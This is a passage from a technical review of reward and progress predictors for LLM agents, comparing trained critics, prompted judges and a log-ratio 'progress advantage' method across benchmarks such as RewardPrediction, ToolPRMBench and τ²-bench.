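*Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues, 2025) trained a critic without rewards or human progress labels. The paper's world model, VLWM, learns from videos of people carrying out tasks and describes in words how each action will change the world. The critic reads a goal and one of these descriptions and outputs a score, where lower is better.

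The training pairs come from cutting up and rearranging the descriptions. Suppose a partial plan is to take a potato and walk to the microwave. Adding the true next step, heating the potato, should lower the cost. Adding a step from an unrelated task, such as oiling a bicycle chain, should raise it. Putting the original steps in random order should raise it too. The loss for each pair is:

L = max(0, 1 + C₊ − C₋)² + 0.01(C₊² + C₋²)

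C₊ is the cost of the better sequence and C₋ the cost of the worse one. The first term is zero when the worse sequence costs at least 1 more than the better one, and the second keeps both costs close to zero. The paper prints a minus sign before the first term, which must be a slip, because it would reward the wrong order. If the extended plan costs 0.2 and the partial plan 0.9, the gap is 0.7, which is 0.3 too small, and the loss is 0.09 + 0.0085, or about 0.10.

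The critic is a Llama-3.2-1B model, smaller than the one Shen and colleagues trained. Its data came from instructional videos, written reasoning, and existing datasets of preferred answers and matching sentences. Training took 2,700 updates of 128 examples each on eight H100 GPUs.

Chen and colleagues tested the critic by adding unrelated steps to the end of a complete plan and checking whether it assigned the lowest cost to the point where the plan was finished. The critic found the right point in 98.4% of plans from instructional videos and 92.7% from first-person recordings, a type of video it was not trained on. On plans from another source that listed only actions, it was right 72.9% of the time for robot tasks and 48.3% for WikiHow articles, where chance is about 12%.

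Some of that drop comes from the missing state descriptions. When Chen and colleagues removed them from the recordings of kitchen work, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 64.0%. StateFactory's score also depends heavily on having the state written out.

The test also resembles the training task, since both use steps from unrelated activities. Real agents fail in less obvious ways, such as heating the wrong potato. An irrelevant step also doesn't usually undo any work. If the agent walks to the toaster after putting the hot potato on the table, the RewardPrediction label stays at 1.00, but the critic has learned to give a plan a worse score when it includes irrelevant steps. Its score reflects whether a sequence of steps is a sensible plan for the goal, which can differ from how close the agent is to the goal.

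### What labels cost, and what a score costs afterwards

The number of actions needed for Monte Carlo labels grows roughly with the square of the task's length. With 16 continuations from every step before the last, a six-step attempt requires about 240 further actions, and a 50-step attempt about 19,600. Sixteen complete attempts are enough for TD labels, and these take 96 actions for a six-step task and 800 for a 50-step task. Xi and colleagues measured the savings on short tasks, and they would probably be much greater on long ones.

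Continuing from a step also requires returning the environment to that step. A text game can restore a saved state, but a sent email or a completed purchase cannot be undone. *ProgRM* gives this difficulty as a reason to avoid Monte Carlo labels for phone and computer agents, whose simulators are slow and often cannot quickly restore an earlier state. Replaying the same actions from the start works only if the environment responds the same way each time. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) calls step-by-step Monte Carlo labelling unreliable, and infeasible for complex long-horizon tasks.

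*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025), which presents a different method also called AgentPRM, avoids this by running only complete attempts and averaging the outcomes of those that pass through the same state and action. But if the state includes the whole history, fewer and fewer attempts share a state and action as a task goes on.

Monte Carlo and TD labels also depend on the policy that produced them. If an agent succeeds once in 87 attempts, all 16 continuations from the start fail 83% of the time, so even a perfect first step will usually get the label 0. *ReARTeR* reports this problem on difficult questions, where the labels are often all zero and the predictor cannot learn which steps were wrong. If a stronger agent could succeed from the same state half the time, a predictor trained on the weaker agent's attempts would score that state far too low. It might also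 rank actions in the wrong order, because it gives low scores to situations that only the weaker agent found difficult. Keeping the predictor accurate requires retraining it on new attempts as the agent improves.

Labels from demonstrations don't depend on the agent. But a new agent may reach states that no demonstration contains, and the predictor's estimates for those states are extrapolations.

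Once trained, the predictor is fast. In *ProgRM*'s tests, a 7-billion-parameter predictor took 0.05 seconds per score, while a Claude model used as a judge took 5.7 seconds without reasoning and 8.5 with it. The difference matters most in search. A beam search that keeps eight states and tries eight actions from each needs up to 1,280 scores for a 20-step task. Computed one at a time, these would take about a minute with the trained predictor and two to three hours with the judge. Running the judge's calls in parallel would reduce the time but not the cost. Collecting labels and training a predictor would rarely be worth it for a few hundred scores on a new task, but is more likely to be for a long training run or a large search, which can need millions.

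## Where do supervised predictors remain better, and where do they fail?

On RewardPrediction, the predictor trained on all five environments has the lowest overall error, but not by much. Shen and colleagues report an EPIC distance of 0.282 for it, compared with 0.297 for StateFactory, 0.322 for the best prompted judge and 0.738 for the VLWM critic. The first three correspond to correlations with the labels of 0.84, 0.82 and 0.79. The overall figures hide large differences between environments:

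| Method | AlfWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | BlocksWorld | TextWorld | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all five environments | 0.178 | 0.283 | 0.285 | 0.489 | 0.177 | 0.282 |
| Trained on the test environment only | 0.212 | 0.305 | 0.242 | 0.472 | 0.203 | 0.287 |
| StateFactory | 0.285 | 0.288 | 0.286 | 0.427 | 0.201 | 0.297 |
| Judge (gpt-oss-20b, medium effort) | 0.366 | 0.391 | 0.374 | 0.363 | 0.115 | 0.322 |
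| VLWM critic | 0.823 | 0.673 | 0.636 | 0.663 | 0.896 | 0.738 |
| Time baseline | 0.532 | 0.508 | 0.535 | 0.589 | 0.536 | 0.540 |

The second row combines five separate models, each tested in its own environment.

Training helps most in AlfWorld, where it raises the correlation to 0.94, compared with 0.84 for StateFactory. An estimator that could only tell expert attempts from random ones would have a distance of about 0.3, so at 0.178 the trained model's estimates must also reflect how far each attempt has got. In ScienceWorld and WebShop, the trained model effectively ties with StateFactory. The judge beats it in TextWorld, with a distance of 0.115 against 0.177 (lower is better), and by a wide margin in BlocksWorld, with 0.363 against 0.489.

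The trained model's overall lead comes entirely from AlfWorld. Over the other four environments, its average distance is 0.309, compared with 0.301 for StateFactory and 0.311 for the judge.

A model trained on 35,000 BlocksWorld pairs still has a distance of 0.472 in BlocksWorld, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the poor result there. Its distance is almost the same, 0.471, in ScienceWorld, which it never saw in training. The model may have learned to recognise purposeful behaviour in general without learning to track the blocks. A judge that reasons can work out each block's position from the log and compare it with the goal.

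The comparison also mixes the effect of training with the effect of model size. The trained predictors have 1.5 billion parameters, while the judge and StateFactory use a model with about 20 billion. A larger trained model might do better in BlocksWorld. The results don't show how much training contributed, because Shen and colleagues did not prompt the 1.5-billion-parameter model as a judge.

The VLWM critic's overall distance is above 0.707, so its scores correlate slightly negatively with the labels. In TextWorld the correlation is −0.61. Reversing the scores there would lower the distance from 0.896 to 0.44, so the critic distinguishes successes from failures but ranks them in the wrong order. It was trained on plans that describe how each action changes the world, whereas game logs are much terser. StateFactory's error is 60% lower than the critic's, but this is a weak result because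 the time baseline's error is also 27% lower.

### How much accuracy is lost outside the training environment?

Shen and colleagues trained a separate model on each of five environments and tested every model on all five. The table compares each model's error in its own environment with its average error in the other four.

| Training environment | Error there | Mean error elsewhere | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
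| AlfWorld | 0.212 | 0.543 | 156% |
| ScienceWorld | 0.305 | 0.613 | 101% |
| WebShop | 0.242 | 0.686 | 183% |
| BlocksWorld | 0.472 | 0.545 | 15% |
| TextWorld | 0.203 | 0.616 | 203% |
| Mean of the errors | 0.287 | 0.600 | 109% |

The paper reports an average increase of 138% but gives no formula. Dividing the two means gives 109%. Averaging the five percentages in the last column gives 132%, which is higher because models with a very low error in their own training environment then count for more. Using the model trained on all five environments as the reference and averaging the increases by test environment gives 140%. None of these matches 138% exactly, but the error at least doubles in all three calculations.

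The BlocksWorld model had less accuracy to lose, so the percentages also make BlocksWorld look like the best training environment for transfer. Correlations are easier to interpret. The mean error corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84 in the training environment and 0.28 in other environments.

That is worse than the time baseline's correlation of 0.42. The trained model does worse than this baseline in 16 of the 20 pairs of training environment and new test environment. Estimates from the model trained on WebShop have essentially no correlation with the labels in AlfWorld, BlocksWorld or TextWorld.

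The best transfer is from AlfWorld to TextWorld, with a distance of 0.414. The two environments have similar text because AlfWorld is built on the TextWorld engine. Transfer in the other direction is worse, at 0.523, and the prompted judge does far better than the transferred predictors in both environments.

Shen and colleagues conclude that supervised predictors overfit to surface patterns in their training domain. The training data makes this easy because a model can rank expert runs above random ones in a simulated shop by detecting signs of a competent shopper, such as a specific search followed by a purchase. Kitchen tasks have no equivalent signs.

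More varied training data might help in new environments, but the experiment doesn't test this because the model trained on all five environments had seen every test environment. A better test would train on four and measure the error on the fifth.

### Tool calls that look right

Random failures are easy to recognise, so RewardPrediction is a weak test of how well predictors handle near-misses. ToolPRMBench (Li et al., January 2026) tests only near-misses, using 984 pairs that each contain a correct action and a plausible wrong one.

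The cases come from four existing sets of tool-use tasks: GTA, ToolTalk, BFCL and ToolSandbox. In GTA and ToolTalk, the wrong actions appear to be single mistakes after a correct history. BFCL and ToolSandbox also include mistakes from complete failed attempts.

Li and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3-4B on 542 pairs from BFCL and ToolSandbox. They kept 445 pairs for testing, including every pair from GTA and ToolTalk. The two sets add up to 987 pairs, three more than the total in the paper's text. No instruction appears in both sets.

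- ToolPRM-Base learned to output only the number of the better action.
- ToolPRM-CoT learned to write a short explanation first, copying examples from GPT-5-mini.
- ToolPRM-GRPO started from a fine-tuned model and then learned by reinforcement. It wrote eight answers to each case, with a reward of 1 for each correct choice and 0 for each wrong one.

The table shows accuracy in percent, where guessing gives 50. The average gives equal weight to the four sources.

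| Model | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1 | 86.7 | 40.8 | 75.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6 | 80.1 | 35.2 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
| ToolPRM-Base | 38.1 | 65.1 | 47.7 | 77.7 | 57.1 |
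| ToolPRM-CoT | 55.1 | 56.9 | 57.7 | 83.0 | 63.2 |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |

ToolPRM-GRPO has the highest average. Training raised this 4-billion-parameter model's average by 29 points over its untrained base, which is in the same table. That comparison separates the effect of training from the effect of size, which RewardPrediction does not do.

But its lead over the prompted models comes from BFCL, one of its two training sources. When BFCL is excluded, it averages 76.0, while the three commercial models average between 84.0 and 84.8. All three beat it on GTA and ToolTalk. GPT-5 also beats it by almost 14 points on ToolSandbox, its other training source, so training on a domain does not guarantee an advantage there.

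### Why prompted models fail on BFCL

All three commercial models score below 50% on BFCL, and untrained Qwen3-4B scores only 30%. With 111 test cases, a score of 44% could be due to chance, but 30% is too low for that. The models must often be choosing the wrong action because it looks better.

In one such case, a user asks an agent to find files with "test" in their names and then copy the images and text files among them into a folder called backup_tests. The correct action is to change to the directory that contains the files first, whereas the wrong action copies them directly by path.

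The copy command in this environment accepts only names in the current directory, whereas on an ordinary Linux system copying by path would work. A model that relies on its general knowledge of the command will choose the more direct action and be wrong. The evaluation prompt describes each function, so the judges probably saw the rule, but they may have given it too little weight.

Larger models don't reliably avoid this mistake. In the Qwen3 family, accuracy on BFCL is 36.7% with 1.7 billion parameters and 35.2% with 14 billion, but on GTA the same increase in size raises accuracy from 50.8% to 74.6%.

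Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in scientific tasks. In *Sci-PRM*, they scored steps from four benchmarks and separated those that call a tool from those that don't. GPT-5-Mini was only slightly worse than their trained model on steps without a tool call but far worse on steps with one.

Human labels also suggest that BFCL is hard to judge. Based on the label shares in Fan et al.'s AgentProcessBench, a judge that marked every BFCL step as correct would be right about 77% of the time, more often than either configuration of GPT-5.2.

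### Can the labels be trusted?

Prompted models also helped filter the pairs for ToolPRMBench. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku each judged whether the supposedly correct action was strictly better than the other. Li and colleagues kept a pair if all three models judged that action better, discarded it if none did, and had people check some of the pairs with mixed votes.

This filtering probably favours prompted models, because it removes pairs that three such models all got wrong. Some of those pairs may have been mislabelled. Others may have depended on a tool rule that all three failed to apply, and training should help most with those.

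The filter also makes the BFCL results puzzling. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku were two of its three verifiers, but in the test each chose the wrong action in more than half of the BFCL pairs. Mixed votes among the verifiers may explain part of this. The form of the question may also matter. The verifiers judged a proposed answer, while the test presents two actions without indicating which is supposed to be right, and the experiments with false expert notes showed that judges are easily swayed by an existing verdict.

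Widespread labelling errors are a less likely explanation. Human judgement agreed with the labels on 96 of the 100 pairs sampled for verification. BFCL makes up more than a third of the benchmark, so about 36 of those pairs should have come from it. Even if all four disagreements were in BFCL, roughly 89% of its labels in the sample would still be right.

Another possibility is that ToolPRM-GRPO learned to recognise who wrote each action. In the cases from failed attempts, an agent wrote the wrong action and a separate annotator model wrote the correction. If their styles differ, a trained predictor can use the difference to pick the correction without understanding the tools. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model also improved on GTA and ToolTalk, where the pairs don't appear to come from this procedure.

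### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning transfer differently

The next table gives the average accuracy on the two training sources and on the two unseen ones. The last column shows the relative change on the unseen sources compared with untrained Qwen3-4B.

| Model | BFCL and ToolSandbox | GTA and ToolTalk | Change on unseen sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 34.0 | 64.9 | – |
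| ToolPRM-Base | 62.7 | 51.6 | −20.4% |
| ToolPRM-CoT | 70.4 | 56.0 | −13.6% |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 78.2 | 79.0 | +21.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 48.7 | 77.4 | +19% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 58.0 | 92.3 | +42% |

Both fine-tuned versions improved on the training sources and got worse elsewhere. Almost all of ToolPRM-Base's decline came from GTA, where its accuracy fell from 63.5% to 38.1%. That is well below chance, so it must have learned a preference that is misleading there.

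Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on both kinds of source, probably because it rewards any reasoning that ends in the right choice, while fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce particular answers or explanations. The reinforcement learning also penalised large departures from the starting model, which may have preserved more of its general ability.

The evidence is limited to one base model and 204 unseen pairs. Even with the gain, ToolPRM-GRPO is only about level with a 14-billion-parameter model not trained for this task, and well behind the commercial models. So for unfamiliar tools, someone who can use a larger prompted model has little reason to train a small one.

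These results also qualify those from RewardPrediction. The predictors that transferred badly there output a number without writing any reasoning and learned only from ranked pairs, so their failure doesn't show that every trained predictor would transfer badly.

### Longer runs and newer judges

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on much longer tasks. Its benchmark, TRAVERSE, contains 1,423 real runs with human labels. The software-engineering and terminal runs average about 30 steps and can reach 200, while the scientific data-analysis runs average about 10.

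Each judge reads a complete run and either identifies the step with the first mistake or reports no mistake. This tests error detection rather than progress estimation, but a progress estimator that misses the decisive mistake will also count the work after it as progress.

The table shows four of the six judges, with all figures in percent. The last two columns are approximate values calculated from the published precision and recall.

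| Judge | First mistake found, software | First mistake found, terminal | Flawed software runs flagged | Clean software runs flagged | Clean terminal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9 | 32.3 | 82 | 55 | 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8 | 29.9 | 71 | 48 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1 | 32.2 | 62 | 34 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2 | 24.6 | 32 | 17 | 51 |

On the long runs, no judge finds the exact step of the first mistake more than a third of the time, though judges often come close. GPT-5.5 is within three steps of the mistake in 48.7% of the software runs. On the short scientific runs, it finds the exact step 63.2% of the time.

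On terminal and software runs, the best judges' F1 scores for detecting failures are only slightly higher than a judge would get by flagging every run. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged runs that are flawed) and recall (the share of flawed runs that are flagged). Rahman and colleagues describe detecting a failure as far easier than locating it, citing F1 scores of up to 88.2 on terminal runs. But three quarters of those runs contain a mistake, so flagging every run would score 85.7. On software runs, flagging every run would score 67.5, and only GPT-5.5 does better, with 69.9. The judges show much clearer skill on scientific runs, where flagging every run would score about 54 and GPT-5.5 scores 80.0.

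The trained alternative is Scout, a 4-billion-parameter verifier. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned it on human-verified step labels from 1,904 software and terminal runs, with explanations written by Gemini 3 Flash. They then applied reinforcement learning.

About 91% of the steps in the collected training data are correct, so a model can do well by marking every step as correct. To prevent this, Rahman and colleagues multiply the model's recall on correct steps by its recall on wrong ones. Marking every step as correct then scores 0, whereas it would score 0.5 if the two recalls were averaged. A model that marks 90% of the correct steps as correct and catches half of the wrong ones scores 0.45. They then combine this step score with a smaller reward for the right verdict on the whole run.

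The paper on Scout reports that it locates mistakes better than the frontier judges and that the skill transfers to scientific runs, which it never saw in training. When Scout chose among several attempts at the same Terminal-Bench task, its choices succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. On SWE-bench Verified, the rates were 78.0% for Scout and 77.4% for the best Gemini judge.

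The first difference is about five tasks out of 89, in the domain that supplied roughly three quarters of the collected training runs. The second is about three tasks out of 500. Scout's advantage is therefore largest where it had the most training data. The same is true of the predictors trained on RewardPrediction.

*SWE-Critix* (2026) reports another case where training corrected a biased judge. The base model, from the Qwen3 family, classified almost every coding run as successful. Fine-tuning reduced this bias, but the model then recognised only 67% of the successful runs. Reinforcement learning raised that figure to 85%. These results come from more than 43,000 test runs, so sampling error should be small. However, the final model identified only 64% of the failures, so it is still a risky source of rewards.

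A prompted judge's performance also depends on how it is used. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) compares attempts in pairs, scores them on three criteria and repeats each evaluation eight times. This improved the selection of attempts in coding, robotics and medical tasks without domain-specific training. Most of the comparisons above use a single prompt, so they may underestimate what a prompted model can do, at least for users who can pay for the extra calls.

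### When is training worth it?

The choice of predictor depends first on how much of the agent's work falls inside the training domain. The predictor trained on AlfWorld has a distance of 0.212 in AlfWorld and 0.543 elsewhere, while StateFactory's distances are 0.285 in AlfWorld and 0.301 on average in the other four domains. If the goal is the lowest average distance, the trained predictor is better only when at least 77% of the tasks come from AlfWorld. Using the averages for all five specialised models raises that threshold to about 97%, because their average lead in their own training domains is so small.

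A system can avoid this trade-off by using the trained predictor only on tasks like those it was trained on and a prompted method on the rest. This requires a reliable way to detect unfamiliar tasks, since the predictor's output may not show that a task is unfamiliar.

Training is most useful when correct behaviour depends on rules that contradict general knowledge, as with the copy command in BFCL. Company policies and internal software probably have many such rules. The BFCL results suggest that including the rule in the tool description is not always enough. The training method also matters. ToolPRM-Base was trained on the same BFCL pairs as ToolPRM-GRPO but scored below 50% on BFCL.

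When the goal and the relevant facts are all in the log, as in TextWorld, training adds less.

Prompting a larger model works well in place of training when the task calls for general reasoning, as on GTA and ToolTalk, but works poorly on BFCL. No study here both trained and prompted the same large model, so the results can't show whether training would still add much at that scale. The small trained predictors are useful partly because running them many times takes little compute.

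That cost advantage is shrinking. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* gets its step scores from a general-purpose model that answers a batch of yes-or-no questions with probabilities, without generating text. One training run includes 19,200 attempts at household tasks, each with up to 50 steps. Scoring all the attempts costs less than $20, or about a tenth of a cent each, and takes under 2% of the training time.

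At that price, saving money on inference is a weak reason to collect labels and train a predictor. The method still needs a question written for each environment. It also includes the outcome of each attempt in the log, and it would have to work without that information to guide an agent during a task. Little is known about the scoring model's training data, so it is hard to be sure that the tasks were new to it.

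Trained predictors of both progress and value also work best when the agent stays the same as in training. A new agent may take actions or write in a style that the training data lacks, which is also a problem for critics for coding agents.

*TokenCast* (2026) measures the effect of such a change on a related task, predicting how many tokens an agent will use. Its supervised predictor was trained on several agent models and tested on a new one. Before adapting to the new model, its error was 1.02 times that of guessing the model's past median. The ratio fell to 0.96 after the predictor adapted to 10 tasks run by the new model, and to 0.95 after 20. A predictor trained from scratch on three of the new model's tasks had a ratio of 1.22.

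A new task domain was a bigger problem. Without adaptation, the predictor's error there was 31% to 47% higher than the error of the agents' own forecasts. These figures are for predictions of token use, so they don't apply directly to progress estimates. But they suggest that a small sample from a new agent is worth collecting, and that old data remains useful after the agent changes.

Prompted judges also change whenever a provider replaces the underlying model. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the newer agents that were slow to report completion almost always named an earlier stage until the customer indicated that the problem was solved, except in tasks that end with a transfer to a person. If a judge built on one of these models is also slow to report completion, a stopping threshold chosen for the previous model could keep the agent working after it has finished the task.

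## Can earlier training or experience replace labels for the task?

Two methods from 2026 reuse earlier training or experience as a middle option between prompting a judge and training a predictor on labels. Progress advantage compares a model that has finished reinforcement learning with an earlier version of the same model. Contextual Early Reward (CER) gives a judge written lessons from earlier attempts at other tasks.

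### An advantage from two versions of one model

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. To keep the model from drifting too far, many algorithms subtract a penalty when the new policy π is more likely to choose an action than the starting policy π_ref, which is called the reference policy. Training then maximises the expected sum of

r(s, a) − β log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s))

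where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own actions, the log ratio is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

Oh, Li and colleagues, in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, read this result backwards. If training made an action more likely, the action must have led to more reward than the alternatives. Their proof starts from a single state s. Given the action values Q*, the best policy in that state maximises

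Σ π(a | s) [Q*(s, a) − β log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s))]

and the solution is

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp(Q*(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

β log(π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = Q*(s, a) − β log Z(s)

Putting this back into the sum cancels every Q* and leaves β log Z(s), so β log Z(s) is the state's value V*(s). The left-hand side therefore equals Q*(s, a) − V*(s), the advantage of the action under the best policy.

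Suppose the agent in the hot-potato task is holding the cold potato and has three options, with β = 0.2 and invented numbers:

| Action | Q* | Probability before training | Probability after training | β × log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to microwave | 0.70 | 0.400 | 0.759 | +0.128 |
| Open a drawer | 0.55 | 0.200 | 0.179 | −0.022 |
| Carry potato to dining table | 0.20 | 0.400 | 0.0623 | −0.372 |

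Z is 17.46, so V* is 0.2 × ln 17.46, or 0.572. Subtracting V* from each Q* gives the last column. Someone who has the two models can compute the same column from their probabilities, without knowing any Q*.

Progress advantage is an advantage, not a measure of how close the agent is to the goal. An ordinary advantage averages zero over the policy's actions, but progress advantage averages +0.07 because V* includes the penalty. Typical actions therefore score higher in states where training changed the policy a lot, which makes scores from different steps harder to compare.

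Each action is a string of tokens. The method computes a log ratio for every token the agent wrote, skips text from the environment, and combines the results into a score for a step or a whole attempt. People outside the developer usually don't know β, but it only multiplies every score by the same constant. Scoring a finished attempt takes one pass through each model and no text generation. Two 9-billion-parameter models together need about 36 GB of memory.

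### Random environments and the missing reward

In a random environment, the value of an action is its reward plus the average value of the states that may follow:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V*(s′)]

The derivation doesn't depend on how Q* is made up, so it still holds. Suppose the microwave works 75% of the time, giving the agent a value of 0.90, and is otherwise broken, giving it 0.10. The average is 0.70, as in the table. The advantage of walking to the microwave is +0.128 whether or not the microwave works.

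The reward is another matter. Rearranging the equations gives

r(s, a) = β log(π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) + V*(s) − E[V*(s′)]

For the walk to the microwave, this is 0.128 + 0.572 − 0.70 = 0, which is correct because walking earns no reward. But the two models supply only the first term. The ratio would be the same in an environment that gave a reward of 0.128 for the walk and left the expected value unchanged.

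The problem is smaller when each action has only one possible result. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the same ratio for ordinary text generation, where the next state is the text so far plus one token. Adding up the rewards of a whole attempt cancels the intermediate values, because each is added once and subtracted once. The total reward is then the value of the starting state plus the sum of the log ratios. Attempts at the same task share a starting state, so ranking them by that sum ranks them by total reward.

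In one example of what the token scores can detect, a correct summary of a post about a job offer was changed so that the offer was 250k instead of 38k and the job was management instead of entry level. A model trained on preferences between whole summaries gave distinctive scores to the wrong words but not to most of the others.

In a random environment, the values no longer cancel, because the next state can be better or worse than the average. The sum of log ratios excludes this difference, which is due to luck. An agent that chose well but found a broken microwave can therefore score higher than one that chose badly and succeeded anyway. This is reasonable for judging decisions but a drawback for finding the attempt that succeeded.

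Oh and colleagues tested this on two types of puzzle. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model themselves, so they knew the true reference policy. For each of 64 unseen puzzles, they generated 128 attempts and picked the one with the highest score. In Sokoban, where the result of each move is certain, the method picked a successful attempt every time. In FrozenLake, where an intended move works only 80% of the time, it beat random choice but did far worse than a perfect selector would.

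### Choosing among eight attempts

The main experiment used agents built on Gemma4-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each agent made eight attempts at every task in four benchmarks: 200 function-calling tasks from BFCL, 100 WebShop tasks, 97 AgentDojo tasks such as handling email and bank payments, and 50 airline customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. The table shows the percentage of chosen attempts that succeeded, with Gemma first and Qwen second.

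| Benchmark | Random choice | One attempt at temperature zero | ThinkPRM-14B | Progress advantage | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 17.5 / 38.5 | 19.0 / 42.5 | 19.0 / 40.0 | 19.0 / 42.5 | 22.0 / 48.0 |
| WebShop | 41.6 / 26.4 | 32.0 / 21.0 | 43.0 / 33.0 | 45.0 / 42.0 | 53.0 / 49.0 |
| AgentDojo | 38.8 / 89.0 | 48.5 / 94.8 | 44.3 / 88.7 | 43.3 / 91.8 | 48.5 / 94.8 |
| Airline | 34.5 / 64.8 | 34.0 / 60.0 | 28.0 / 58.0 | 48.0 / 72.0 | 58.0 / 78.0 |
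| Average | 33.1 / 54.7 | 33.4 / 54.6 | 33.6 / 54.9 | 38.8 / 62.1 | 45.4 / 67.5 |

Progress advantage closes about half of the gap between random choice and a perfect selector. ThinkPRM-14B has the best average of the trained reward models in this comparison but barely beats random choice. It was trained on mathematical reasoning, so these tasks are outside its training domain.

Choosing among eight attempts beats a single attempt at temperature zero only on WebShop and Airline. It does no better on BFCL and does worse on AgentDojo.

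In a separate WebShop test, Oh and colleagues included a predictor trained for the task. They retrained Xi and colleagues' AgentPRM on 8,000 attempts. With a Qwen2.5-7B agent, the chosen attempt succeeded 35% of the time with either progress advantage or ThinkPRM-14B, 33% with AgentPRM and 31% with random choice. Oh and colleagues write that AgentPRM "largely underperforms", but it trailed progress advantage by two tasks out of 100.

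Further training on the task helps somewhat. When the researchers trained the same agent on WebShop with GRPO and compared it with its version before that training, the success rate of the chosen attempts rose from 35% to 38%. This training uses the task's rewards, so the method no longer avoids labels. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) goes further by alternately training a scoring model and an agent on the task, and using the scoring model's log ratios as rewards for individual steps.

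### The choice of how to combine the scores

A designer has to turn thousands of token scores into one number. Oh and colleagues tried 25 rules, such as averaging the token scores within each step and taking the lowest average. For each model and benchmark, the main results use whichever rule worked best for that model on that benchmark.

This makes the method look better than it is. On the 50 Airline tasks, the success rate of random choice would vary by roughly 4 points from one draw to the next. The best of 25 unrelated random rules would therefore beat the average by about 8 points. The real rules overlap, so the effect is probably smaller, but it could still explain much of Qwen's 7-point gain on Airline. Qwen's gain of almost 16 points on WebShop is too large for this effect to explain.

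When the paper applies one rule to all benchmarks, the average rank of progress advantage among eight methods worsens from 1.50 to 2.44. It is still first, ahead of ThinkPRM-14B at 3.38 and random choice at 3.44. However, the researchers chose this rule using the same test results, and the paper describes it inconsistently. In the text, the rule is the average over tokens and the highest step, but in the table's caption it is the last token of the last step.

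The best rule for combining token scores varies in ways that are hard to guess, and a new user has no test results to help choose one. For predicting success on Airline, the best rule takes the highest token score in each step and averages these scores over the steps. On τ²-bench's Retail tasks, the best rule uses the lowest token score in the last step. Tuning the rule on a few dozen attempts with known outcomes still uses labels, although far fewer than a trained predictor needs.

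### Predicting success in customer service

Oh and colleagues also tested on τ²-bench whether the score separates successful conversations from failed ones, and compared it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 prompted as a judge. The figures are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance.

| Agent | Airline, progress advantage | Airline, Sonnet 4.6 | Retail, progress advantage | Retail, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-4B | 0.865 | 0.615 | 0.690 | 0.852 |
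| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.720 | 0.726 | 0.678 | 0.899 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.715 | 0.864 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.799 | 0.715 | 0.664 | 0.656 |
| Average | 0.781 | 0.644 | 0.687 | 0.818 |

Progress advantage does better than the judge for three of the four agents on Airline, and the judge does better for three of the four on Retail. The Airline result is uncertain because each agent made only 50 attempts, and Qwen3-14B succeeded in only six. For that agent, the 95% interval runs from 0.44 to 0.96 for progress advantage and from 0.28 to 0.73 for the judge. The two methods' intervals overlap for every agent, and the paper does not claim the difference is significant.

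Differences between the tasks may explain the contrast. Retail requests often end in one decisive action, such as an exchange or a changed order, which a judge can compare with what the customer asked for. Airline tasks depend more on applying the company's rules throughout a conversation, and sometimes the right outcome is a refusal. In one example, the agent correctly declines to cancel a booking. The trained model assigns low probabilities to the phrases about the cancellation rules, but the ratio to the earlier model is mostly positive for them.

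On Airline, the average scores of successes and failures also differ from the start of the conversation. On Retail, they stay close until near the end, so the score would be of little use for stopping a bad attempt early.

Comparing the two models adds less than the theory might suggest. With the best of the 25 rules in each case, the ratio has an average AUROC of 0.732 across both domains, compared with 0.679 for the trained model's log-probability alone and 0.695 for the earlier model's alone. DeepConf, which also uses only the trained model's probabilities but has a fixed rule, averages about 0.56 in its better version. Being able to choose the rule may therefore matter more than having the second model.

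### Checkpoints and optimal training

The method needs the weights of both models, and many developers publish only the final one. But the scoring pair can come from a different model than the agent. When the Gemma4-4B pair scored Airline conversations by Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B, its AUROCs were 0.754 and 0.727, about the same as those of the agents' own pairs. A small open pair might also work for a closed agent, but the experiments cover only open agents.

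The earlier model should also be the one from just before reinforcement learning. Of the five pairs in the paper, only Olmo3's meets this condition. The other four use the base model, so their ratios also reflect any supervised fine-tuning done before reinforcement learning, including the switch to a chat format.

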